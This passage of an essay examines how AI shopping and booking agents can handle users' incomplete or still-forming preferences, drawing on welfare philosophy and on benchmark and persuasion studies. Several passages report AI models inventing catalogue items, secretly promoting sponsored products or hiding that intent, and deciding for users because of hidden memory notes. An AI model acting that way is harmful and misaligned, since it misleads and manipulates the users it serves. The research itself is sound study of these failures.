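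The rule can also turn conflicting answers into a range. If a traveller's stated prices imply that an hour is worth $22 and their choices imply $35, the direct flight is better when it costs less than $22 extra per hour saved, and the cheaper flight is better above $35. The agent lacks an answer only between those figures. The range becomes useless if how a question is worded can move a person's answers almost anywhere.

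Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to narrow it by leaving out suspect choices. Fumagalli explains that in later work, Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if the person had the information to understand the options but misunderstood them, and would otherwise have chosen differently. A morning choice made in the belief that suitcases were free might count as a mistake if the fee was on the page.

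The time of day is harder to deal with. One might leave out the evening choices because a tired person gives in to temptation, or the morning choices because someone who has just slept well underestimates how miserable the layover will be. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice cannot settle this kind of dispute.

### Looking for a rational self underneath

Other economists have tried to fill the gaps by working out what the person would have chosen with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. Hausman calls this preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this method treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has shown that such an agent exists.

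They imagine a cafeteria customer, Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he can't work out from those facts alone how much enjoyment a given improvement in health is worth. If reasoning doesn't settle that question, he can take the item at the front, which he still feels drawn to, without violating any principle of reasoning.

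So removing every error from Joe's thinking may not produce a single true preference between cake and fruit. SuperReasoner could force himself to choose a fixed ranking, but an imaginary person's arbitrary ranking is not what Joe wanted all along.

The same difficulty arises when people who own a mug value it more than people who don't. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, the median valuations were $7.12 for owners and $3.12 for non-owners. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the owners' figure is too high or the non-owners' too low. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. If two suppliers sell identical electricity, a household that picks the more expensive tariff has presumably made one.

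Fumagalli replies that nobody needs to assume an inner agent. An economist can check whether a person's preferences are consistent and rest on accurate information without making any claim about the process that produced them. *The Econ Within or the Econ Above* similarly distinguishes sound reasoning from consistent preferences. These replies answer the complaint about psychology, but they do not show that only one consistent set of preferences fits each person, and Fumagalli accepts that an economist may recover only a range.

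For the booking agent, the suitcase fee is like the electricity tariff. Almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so the agent can correct the traveller's factual mistakes with some confidence. The trade-off between money and time is more like the choice between cake and fruit, and the agent has much weaker grounds for correcting how much the traveller cares about each.

### How much information is enough

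Philosophers including Richard Brandt and Peter Railton have their own version of purification. They argue, roughly, that what is good for a person is what that person would want if fully informed. This explains why getting what you asked for can leave you no better off, as happens to the traveller who gets the cheap ticket they requested and then pays $120 for two suitcases.

Railton asks what a person's informed self would want for the actual self, rather than for itself. The two can differ because information can remove the need for things. Someone who knew every street in Washington would not need a map, but would advise a first-time visitor to take one.

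Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable, partly because some facts about a life may be available only to someone who has lived it. To compare a quiet life in one village with a life of constant travel, the adviser would need to have lived both. But a person who remembers the travel can no longer experience the village as someone who has never left it.

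Connie Rosati objects that even if such an adviser existed, we might have no reason to obey. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. An adviser who had absorbed every possible life might be so unlike the traveller that the traveller would reject the advice. Rosati also objects that the theory identifies people with their current motives, although their ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are themselves part of what motivates them.

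Fumagalli avoids much of this by not requiring full information. On this weaker theory, people need only accurate information about the options in front of them, and how much they need can vary with the choice. This works well for flights, where baggage fees, refund rules and transit visas cover most of what a traveller might not know, but less well for choosing a career or deciding whether to have children. In every case, an agent that acts on what the user *would* want is guessing, and it can avoid most of the guessing by telling the user about the suitcases.

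### What people want to want

A person can know all about their evening habits and still wish those habits were different, and more information would not help them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. In Frankfurt's view, people make a desire their own by endorsing it on reflection, so an addict who fights the craving and loses acts on a desire that is not their own.

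*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies this to social media feeds. Suppose a user scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. Brown lists six possible explanations, including that the user enjoys such videos, was hate-watching, or was talking to a spouse while the video played. The user may also have found the video eye-catching but consider such videos a waste of time. A system that records only the twelve seconds will probably show more similar videos in every case.

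An experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, which Brown cites, suggests that such wishes are common. The researchers let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Overall, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This supports the two-selves model's idea that people may, on reflection, want less of what they keep choosing. They may also want things they haven't been choosing. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) gives the example of a user who would like thoughtful history videos but hasn't usually watched them.

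But reflection is not always a better guide. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but really wants to paint. Suppose instead that her parents had taught her to admire the law so much that she endorses her career on reflection and regards her urge to paint as a weakness. Frankfurt's distinction alone would then support her staying in law. A user's wish to watch more lectures may similarly come from what their colleagues admire.

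Brown partly answers this by also requiring self-understanding, and thinks recommender systems can help people gain it. For example, the BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. These recommendations led her to consider whether she was bisexual, though they didn't settle the question.

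The same process can mislead people. In one of Brown's invented cases, Farah thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim but notices that her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like one, and cuts back contact with her conservative relatives. The system had chosen the posts mainly because of her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to show users what makes them "similar" to other people. A feed that showed House only what she requested might never have led her to the question, so Brown also suggests controls that still let users discover things they did not request. For instance, a platform could notify users that they often engage with posts popular among a certain group and ask whether they want more.

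### Tastes the system helped to form

A user can have an informed, consistent and sincere preference that exists only because of what the software left out. The social theorist Jon Elster called preferences shaped by a lack of options "adaptive preferences" and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raises the same problem for people living in deprivation, who may stop wanting what they cannot have. If satisfying preferences were all that mattered, making people expect less would count as helping them.

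A booking agent that never showed trains could have a milder effect of this kind. Its user might stop thinking of rail as a way to travel and honestly report no interest in it. Showing trains for a few months might reveal the problem, but asking again would not. Adaptation can also be healthy, as when someone who can no longer ski because of bad knees comes to love birdwatching. Adaptation is more suspect when someone chose to impose the limit, and even more so when they profit from it.

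L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it and it changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Pettigrew thinks someone deciding whether to have such an experience can reasonably consider how similar people have fared, though philosophers dispute this. Recommender systems have plenty of such data. But parents who say they are satisfied are judging by standards they acquired as parents, which the person deciding may not share.

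In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew asks how much weight a decision should give to a person's past, present and future values. Suppose the traveller who loves small hotels could learn to love chains. Their present self rates a small hotel 6 and a chain 3, while their later self would rate them 4 and 9. If the later self has weight *w* and the present self 1 − *w*, the chain scores 3 + 6*w* and the small hotel 6 − 2*w*, so the chain scores higher when *w* exceeds 3/8.

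The calculation assumes that a 6 means the same to both selves. It also counts the preferences of a later self who will love chains only if the agent keeps booking them, so an agent could create the preferences that justify its bookings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that informed-preference theories are little help here, because the later values need not be any better informed than the earlier ones. A shift penalty would reduce what the agent gains by changing the user's preferences in this way.

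### Teaching and manipulation

A piano student and someone who has come to believe conspiracy theories may be equally pleased with their new preferences, so the difference between them must be in how their preferences changed.

Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, from "shaping", which uses flaws in their decision-making to move them towards one option. Infante and colleagues object that this distinction again assumes an inner self that only reasons can properly influence. But teaching depends on tone, timing and encouragement as well as reasons. A teacher's praise may keep a child practising the piano without giving the child a new reason to play.

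Brown also discusses Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. Their example is a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people feel stressed, defeated or worthless. An advertiser using that information would depend on its targets not knowing why the advertisement arrived at that moment.

One test of an influence is whether it would still work if its purpose were explained honestly. A piano teacher could say "I'm praising you because I want you to keep practising" without spoiling most lessons. If a travel site said "We list layovers first because those airlines pay us more", most travellers would look further down the page. The test is incomplete because some influences work even on people who understand them, such as the many gamblers who know how a casino makes its money.

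It also matters whether the change leaves people able to reconsider. A pupil who comes to love the piano can still judge whether the hours are worth it, and can give it up. Viewers of conspiracy videos often learn to distrust anyone who might correct them. This difference between the piano and Bob's conspiracy theories is relevant even when the numbers in the two examples are identical. A booking agent passes both tests if it explains that a layover requires a visa, and fails at least the first if it hides direct flights until its user stops asking for them.

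### Health, freedom and the duties of an assistant

Some theories of welfare do not start from preferences. Mental-state theories base welfare on experiences such as pleasure or happiness. Objective-list theories hold that goods such as health, education and friendship benefit people whether or not they want them. Their best argument comes from adaptive preferences, since an objective list can explain why a person who has learned to expect nothing is still badly off. Amartya Sen's alternative is to look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions* recommends this approach for designing platforms, partly because behaviour shows only some of what a person could do.

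These standards are least convincing for people whose lives don't fit the list. A hermit may have considered friendship carefully and decided against it, and a feed that kept recommending social events for their own good would be a nuisance. Measuring happiness instead is not neutral either. Infante and colleagues note that people's reports of their life satisfaction depend on which part of their life they have just been thinking about.

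Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the norms appropriate to its role, and that a general assistant should therefore act as a good assistant would. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what the user wants and doesn't assume that a preference from one setting applies in another. When the options are hard to compare, it helps the user make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It considers the user's deeper values as well as the latest request, lets those values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others.

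They argue that current training already works partly this way. The people who compare chatbots' answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, rather than saying what they want for their own lives. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that the standard set by such training stays as it was when the developer collected the judgments, while users and the world keep changing.

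Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as a guide for some tasks. They give the example of travel planning, where people usually know how to weigh time against comfort, so a single score can be a reasonable guide for a system that does nothing else. The assistant's role matters more when there is no clear way to score the options, or when the assistant serves someone for years.

Someone still has to define the assistant's role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to agree on the norms, but for now companies mostly write them. Existing roles can also be poor models, since some human travel agents have earned commission on what they sold. Even an assistant that respects its user's values has to decide whether the user's choice in the evening or their regret the next morning better reflects those values.

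### The case for leaving people alone

Any standard that corrects a person's preferences gives someone else a say in that person's life. Anti-paternalists object that nobody has earned that say, least of all a company that gains from the outcome. Travellers who misjudge a layover suffer for it and can learn from the mistake, but if an agent books for them and misjudges what they would have wanted on reflection, they may never find out, because they see only the ticket it bought.

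Infante and colleagues' work strengthens this reply. If there is often no true preference beneath a person's inconsistent choices, then a planner who claims to have found one has made it up. Inconsistency also doesn't always need correcting. Someone who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front may have no complaint about either lunch. Robert Sugden, one of Infante's co-authors, builds a positive theory on this in a book that Collins reviews in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*. Sugden's approach is contractarian, which means it judges arrangements by whether the people involved could agree to them, without a planner adding up their welfare.

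Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who defend gentle "nudges" towards better choices, argue that some paternalism is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at the front, and if the display affects what customers choose, the director can't simply follow their preferences. They conclude that the director might as well display the food in whatever way does customers the most good. But having to choose an order does not mean having to choose it for the customers' good. A booking site can sort by price, tell travellers it has done so, and let them sort by hours instead or change the default permanently.

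Anti-paternalism allows people to get help resisting their own habits when they choose that help themselves. The phone users in the experiment set their own limits, and a traveller could tell an agent to refuse any upgrade requested after 9 p.m. In both cases, the user has authorised the restriction. Anti-paternalism also counts against engagement ranking when a platform imposes it on people who never asked for it.

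Anti-paternalism is weakest where the user has made no choice to respect. Thoma (2020) asks how economists can keep the anti-paternalist ideal when people choose differently in different contexts. The same question arises when a user tells an agent to "just book something". The agent has to use some standard, and the user may be unable to check which one. Anti-paternalists can still insist that the agent disclose its standard and make it easy to change.

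### Which ticket to buy

Suppose the direct flight again costs $180 more than the cheap one and saves six hours. The cheap flight's fee for two suitcases reduces the difference to $60, or $10 for each hour saved.

| Standard | What the agent would do |
|---|---|
| Current preferences | Book the cheap flight if the written request counts, or the direct one if the evening choices do |
| Choices that never conflict | Drop the poor flight, then wait for choices made with the fee in view |
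| Informed preferences | Book the direct flight, since $10 an hour is below every figure the traveller has given |
| Second-order desires | Book the cheap flight, unless the traveller would also endorse paying $60 to save six hours |
| An objective list | Weigh rest against savings by the list, whatever the traveller prefers |
| Norms of a good assistant | Show both full prices, mention the wish to save, and let the traveller decide if it is still a close call |
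| Anti-paternalism | Follow the request for a cheap flight, disclose the fee, and let the traveller change the instruction |

If the agent shows both totals before buying, the traveller can choose between them in a few seconds. This would satisfy most of these standards, or at least provide the choice they require. The standards conflict more when the agent can't ask, or when its earlier suggestions have shaped the answer it would get. In those cases, the designer has to pick a standard and should tell the traveller which one.

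## Helping someone form a preference

An agent can show a traveller two full prices and leave the choice to them, because travellers understand money. That doesn't work for someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth. If the agent asks what depth they want, they may admit they don't know, which uses up a question. They may also guess or say they don't care, and the agent could take either reply as a preference and filter out the boots that would have suited them.

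Rewording the question won't help, because the buyer first needs something to form a view from.

### What a buyer can state, recognise or learn

Saracay and colleagues sort a product's features by what a particular user needs before the user can state a preference about them. They take the category names from information economics, where buyers can judge a search good before buying it, an experience good only after using it, and a credence good perhaps never.

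| Kind of feature | What the user can do | The agent's move | In hiking boots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | State a preference when asked | Ask | Size, budget |
| Experience | Recognise a preference on seeing options | Show examples | Ankle height |
| Credence | Form a preference after an explanation | Explain | Lug depth |

Suppose the agent asks a boot buyer for a size and a budget, and the buyer says 43 and up to $150. The buyer doesn't know how high the boots should be, so the agent shows two pairs at about the same price, one cut below the ankle and one above. The buyer immediately says the high pair looks stiff and hot. For lug depth, the agent gives an explanation instead of pictures, because the buyer couldn't tell from pictures what difference the depth makes. It says that lugs are the rubber studs on the sole, and that deep ones grip mud while shallow ones are more comfortable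 on hard paths. The buyer mostly crosses wet fields, and now wants deep lugs.

A mountain guide could have named a lug depth straight away, so the kind of feature to ask about depends on the person as well as the product. The agent could also have asked where the buyer walks and worked out the lug depth itself. That is quicker, but a buyer who might have given up some grip for comfort would not see the trade-off.

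The CoPref model treats each preference as either formed or not, but examples can also change how much a feature matters to someone. *Recommending Products When Consumers Learn Their Preference Weights* describes a car buyer who discovers on a test drive that they had undervalued trunk space and overvalued a sunroof. This changes how the buyer rates every other car on the list, including those they have already rejected.

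### Twenty-five people shopping for a sweater

Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, such as price, material, neckline and shoulder style, participants could answer directly, say that they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. Participants then stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

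The study supports the claim that people often can't answer a plain question about a feature, even for something as familiar as a sweater. It provides less evidence about whether the help worked, because the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, and people readily answer when someone asks twice. A comparison group that got the same question again without help would have shown how many would have answered anyway. More people may also need help than the study suggests, because it counted "I don't care" as a settled view, and someone who has never heard of a raglan shoulder may well say that.

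The sample was small, mostly young, and recruited by word of mouth, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

### Agents that search well and teach badly

CoShop, the benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built on this model, tests agents on clothes, films and books, with 100 simulated shoppers for each. Each shopper stands for a real customer, and the target is an item that customer recently bought or rated highly. The shopper starts with slightly too few preferences for a search to find the target. The agent can ask 20 questions and show ten items over up to five turns of conversation. It then searches further and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. The score is the share of shoppers who pick the target.

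Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on average when it received every preference at the start, but about 28% when it had to draw them out in conversation.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Most of these figures have a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so small gaps between models mean little. But surprisingly, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and older model, has the best average. It usually took all five turns, showed the most examples and drew out the most preferences.

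The main failure was that most conversations taught shoppers little about what they wanted. No model drew out more than 54% of the shoppers' preferences in any of the three catalogues. The agents almost never explained a technical feature, so shoppers didn't form the preferences that depended on an explanation. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. GPT-4.1 mini kept talking, but in 35% of its conversations the shopper asked for more detail about an item and the model only repeated features the shopper had already mentioned. Claude Haiku 4.5 described items that weren't in the catalogue in 47% of its conversations.

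Some shoppers also missed the right item when it was recommended to them. GPT-5.2 included the target among its five clothing recommendations for 65% of shoppers, but only 56% picked it. Sometimes the agent's description left out the features that mattered, but more often the shopper hadn't formed the preference that would have distinguished the target from the other four.

Access to a shopper's past ratings didn't help the two models that Saracay and colleagues tried it on. But replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with ones that listed every feature in the catalogue raised the share of preferences it drew out from 44% to 61%, and its average score from 36% to 46%. A real shopper, unlike the simulated one, would get bored reading a list of 77 features, so an agent would have to pick the few on which the leading options differ.

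### Preferences that appear along the way

*AcCoRD* has 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel-booking scenarios, and varies how the user's preferences become known. The table gives the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested. A score of 1 means that the purchase or booking always satisfied preferences of that kind.

| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
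|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | A shoe size that the user gives only when asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | Protein powder without genetically modified ingredients, if possible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | Strawberry flavour, which is unavailable, so vanilla will do | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | Carbon-fibre plates, which the user wants only after hearing of them | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Flexible preferences score well partly because the user gives some credit even when the agent misses them. Unachievable preferences take more work because the agent has to find out what the user wants, notice that nobody sells it, and agree with the user on a substitute. Triggered preferences come closest to preferences that form during the conversation, and the agent can't discover them by asking before it has mentioned the feature.

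Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every preference in at most 29% of shopping scenarios and 21% of travel ones. The other models, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, did so less often. This measure is strict, since an agent that met each of five preferences 76% of the time would meet all five only 25% of the time if its misses were independent.

The researchers also tried a prompt that made the agent state, before each step, whether it was still uncertain about a relevant preference. If it was, it had to write to the user. Otherwise, it had to act. The stronger models behaved much as before and did not consistently improve. The weaker ones asked too many questions and ran out of turns. Llama finished 96% of the travel tasks without the prompt and 23% with it.

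One plausible reason is that an agent can be certain about every preference it has thought of and still not have mentioned the carbon-fibre plates. Prompting the agent to point out how the leading options differ might help more. The gain from fuller descriptions in CoShop also suggests this.

All of these scores belong to older models. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026), which covers a benchmark for a different kind of task, records the arrival of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 8 July 2026, the day it archived Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can run CoShop on a newer model, but its package page lists no newer scores. Newer models may well do better, but greater general ability doesn't guarantee it, because the larger GPT and Claude models in CoShop tended to end the conversation early and do more of the work alone.

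### What a simulated shopper leaves out

Both benchmarks use language models in place of users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how lifelike such users are by comparing 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people.

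Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user also changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

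The simulated user in *AcCoRD* caused some of the missed preferences. The researchers found that, even after the agent had named the relevant feature, the user failed to reveal a triggered preference 22% of the time in shopping and 25% in travel. An agent that mentioned every such feature once would therefore learn of only about 75% of the triggered preferences in travel, not far above Claude's 0.65. The shopping score of 0.23 is much too low for this to explain, but it is based on only about 35 preferences, and some of those are strange. In one scenario, the user wants a tub of protein powder with 19 servings, but only realises it when the agent says "19 servings". An agent that uncovers this has found a hidden fact, and it's hard to see what preference the user has formed.

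CoShop has a similar weakness. It uses a customer's purchases to determine which features of the target the simulated shopper can state. The shopper can name a feature if the customer chose it much more often than its share of the catalogue would suggest. The shopper needs examples if the customer chose it about as often as its share would suggest, and an explanation if it is rare in the catalogue or in the customer's purchases. Most real people can name a budget and a colour, but under these rules only 14% of the simulated clothes shoppers can state a price preference when asked, and 29% need an explanation before they know what colour they want.

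These rules strongly affect the scores. GPT-5.2 averaged 28% under the purchase-based rules and 57% when Saracay and colleagues let any question, example or explanation bring out any preference.

A deeper problem would remain even with a more lifelike simulator, because each simulated shopper has a correct answer from the start. CoPref describes users as constructing their preferences, but CoShop scores an agent by whether it leads them to one item chosen in advance. If people do form preferences during the conversation, two good conversations could lead the same buyer to different pairs of boots, and the buyer could be happy with either. The benchmark would mark at least one of those conversations as a failure. The people in the study by Zhou and colleagues were also playing customers with set goals, so the study's comparison doesn't test whether simulators form preferences as people do.

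Training on such simulated users may still help. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives each one a hidden tree of wishes, from general to specific. A user who says "maybe a smaller animal?" is starting to realise that they want a pet in their story or picture, and the assistant earns a reward for helping them realise it. Saracay and colleagues report that assistants trained this way satisfied real users better. This is the most encouraging evidence for the method, although satisfaction can also rise when an assistant is pushing someone else's products.

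### How examples steer

An agent can show only a few examples, and the buyer forms a view from those. If it shows three pairs of boots that differ mainly in waterproofing, the buyer will probably care about waterproofing and may never think about weight. In a controlled shopping experiment, a feature influenced people's purchases more when a recommendation tool included it, and the effect could carry over to later choices made without the tool.

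The examples a model shows can shape a user's preferences without anyone intending it. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models the same 3,600 hotel-booking tasks, and the average price they booked ranged from $247 to $393 a night. More capable models chose more consistently, but they didn't converge on the same balance of price and quality. The study measured bookings rather than examples, but a model that favours expensive hotels when it books would probably also favour them when it picks three to show, which would change the user's idea of what a normal hotel costs.

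Sometimes the steering is deliberate. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* uses the term "double agents" for shopping tools that help buyers choose while influencing them on behalf of sellers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how strong such influence can be. In the experiment, 2,012 regular readers chose an eBook through a search page or a chatbot, and a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored.

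| How the sponsored books appeared | Readers who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of a search page | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Promoted by the chatbot | 61.2% |
| Promoted, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Promoted by a chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% |

Position alone made little difference, and the gap between the first two rows could be chance. What the chatbot wrote about the books mattered far more. Only 22% of the readers in the third row noticed any bias. The label lowered the share by 5.7 points, but the data are also consistent with no effect or a reduction of about 12 points.

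The readers had little at stake. Only about a third of them preferred the book they had chosen to a dollar in cash, so someone spending $200 on boots may be harder to influence. Readers who used a chatbot rated the experience more highly than those who used search, but were no surer that the book suited them. A company that judges its agent by a satisfaction survey could completely miss that the agent is steering users.

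### Choosing examples a buyer can learn from

Varied examples help people find out what they care about. In example-critiquing, a tool shows some options and the user says what is wrong with them. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *Preference-Based Search Using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, added examples chosen to prompt users to express further preferences, and found that these could raise a user's chance of finding their best option by up to 78%. In a separate user study, example-critiquing led to almost three times the decision accuracy of filling in a search form, with slightly more effort.

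The examples should vary so that it is possible to tell which feature a person is reacting to. If the high boots cost $180 and the low ones $120, a buyer who picks the low pair may be reacting to the height or to the price. Where the catalogue allows it, showing both heights at each price would separate the two.

An agent doesn't have to start by showing examples. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), 328 people chose between possible replies in scripted conversations. They preferred questions about features early on, and example items once their wishes were more concrete. The study recorded only which replies people liked, so a different order might have led them to better products. Starting with questions also makes sense for the boots, since the agent needs a size and a budget before it can find examples worth showing.

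Each example should also come with its main drawback. "Grips well in mud, less comfortable on roads" gives the buyer a reason to reject the boot as well as to buy it. Assistants can easily start leaving the drawback out. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested them on 20 questions about personal choices. With neutral notes about the user in memory, at most 3% of answers told the user what to do without laying out the trade-off. The share rose when the memory suggested that the user liked short answers, and rose most when the researchers had planted a preference there. The user can't see the stored note, so they can't tell why the assistant decided for them. An agent could include the drawback in even its shortest answers, and name any stored preference it relied on.

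Buyers also need reasons they can check. They can look up "the lugs are 5 mm deep, according to the maker" on the product page, but they have no way to test "these are best for you". The evidence for this is mostly indirect, and comes from the invented items in CoShop and from readers' failure to notice persuasion. Even with checkable reasons, an agent can steer a buyer by choosing which true statements to make.

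A developer can measure how much the examples still steer buyers by randomly assigning different sets of examples to buyers who make the same request. Suppose one group sees mostly high boots and the other mostly low ones, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second choose a high pair. About 100 buyers in each group would usually be enough to detect this gap. Before anyone pays, the developer then shows each group the other set and lets them choose again. If the gap disappears, the first set had only limited what buyers knew about, and a wider selection fixes the problem. If the gap remains, the first examples have shaped what these buyers want.

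## Acting on an incomplete instruction

However well an agent helps a user form a view, it eventually has to buy something, usually with part of the user's preference still missing. It can act on its best guess, ask a question, show a few options, or act in a way that the user can reverse. The best choice depends largely on how valuable the user's attention is and whether the user would notice a mistake.

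### Comparing the four moves

The traveller to Washington in the earlier example has a 0.6 probability of being a money-saver, who values the cheap flight at 100 and the direct flight at 60, and a 0.4 probability of being a time-saver, who values them at 20 and 90. Booking the direct flight without asking yields 72 on average, and asking a question that is answered perfectly yields 96 minus the cost of asking.

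Now suppose the agent books the cheap flight on a ticket that the traveller can cancel, and that cancelling costs 10 in fees and trouble. Money-savers keep the ticket and get 100. Time-savers who notice the layover switch to the direct flight and end up with 80, while those who don't notice get 20. If *s* is the share of time-savers who notice and switch, the expected result is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (80*s* + 20(1 − *s*)) = 68 + 24*s*.

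| What the agent does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Books the direct flight at once | 72 |
| Asks at a cost of 5, and the answer is always right | 91 |
| Asks at a cost of 5, and the answer is right 80% of the time | 80.6 |
| Shows both tickets at a cost of 8, and the choice is right 95% of the time | 85.4 |
| Books the cheap flight, and every time-saver switches | 92 |
| Books the cheap flight, and half the time-savers switch | 80 |
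| Books the cheap flight, and no time-saver switches | 68 |

Booking first beats a perfect question only when the question costs more than 28 − 24*s*, where *s* is the share of time-savers who notice the wrong flight. If they all notice, the threshold is 4, because everyone has to answer a question but only people with the wrong flight have to cancel. If half notice, the threshold is 16. If fewer than one in six notice, the agent would do better to simply book the direct flight. These figures ignore the effort of reading the confirmation, which money-savers have to read too. If reading it costs more than 1, a perfect question that costs 5 is better even when every time-saver notices.

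The agent could also book the direct flight first and let money-savers switch, on the same cancellation terms. That yields 72 + 18*s*, where *s* is now the share of money-savers who switch. If half of them switch, the result is 81, slightly better than starting with the cheap flight. So when users often overlook mistakes, the agent should start with the option that does less harm if nobody corrects it, even if the user probably wants the other one. However, money-savers may be less likely to notice a mistake, because a confirmation shows a nine-hour layover but doesn't usually show that a cheaper ticket existed.

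Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that makes this comparison. Like the system of Dong and colleagues, it estimates what an answer would be worth, but it also simulates how the user would correct its actions. In one test, the agent had to answer ambiguous questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, the agent asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer clarifications in total (questions plus corrections) than the other methods tested.

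The second test involved cooking for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, the method satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked. Reasoning models that decided for themselves when to ask tended to ask less as they reasoned more. Both tests used simulated users who started with a definite intent, so they could recognise a wrong answer more easily than many real users could.

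A simple cap on questions also works fairly well. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited eight language models to between one and three questions in customer-service tasks. The models kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions, and their measured demand on the user's attention fell by 36–73%. This measure includes a penalty for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human judges agreed with the measure 75% of the time about which took more effort.

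### Mistakes that nobody undoes

The option to undo a choice doesn't help a user who can't recognise the mistake. A traveller who never hears about the direct flight has no reason to cancel the one the agent booked. Someone who slips in a wet field may blame the mud and not realise that the agent bought boots with shallow lugs. Users may also discover a mistake too late, as when the traveller learns about a suitcase fee at the airport. Even a user who notices may keep the purchase, since people often value a thing more once they own it and can find reasons for choices they never made.

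A low cancellation rate is therefore poor evidence of good service. In the flight example, if every time-saver notices the layover, 40% of all travellers cancel and the average result is 92. If none notice, nobody cancels and the average is 68. A company trying to reduce cancellations could succeed by making its confirmations vaguer.

The agent can make mistakes easier to spot by stating its assumption and the alternative: "I booked the cheaper flight, with a nine-hour layover. A direct flight costs $180 more, and you can still switch until Tuesday." If this message raises the share of time-savers who switch from 50% to 90%, it adds 9.6 points, and the user only has to read two sentences.

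Some steps can't be undone. If a buyer's agent tells a seller that the buyer would pay up to $500, the agent can't make the seller forget the figure. An agent should ask the buyer before it reveals information like that, even if the buyer can still reject the final deal.

### Why an unsure agent has reason to defer

Researchers model this kind of help as an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, determined by the human's preferences. Only the human knows those preferences, and the robot starts with probabilities over what they might be. The shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn the preferences and the human a reason to teach them, without anyone adding either as a separate goal.

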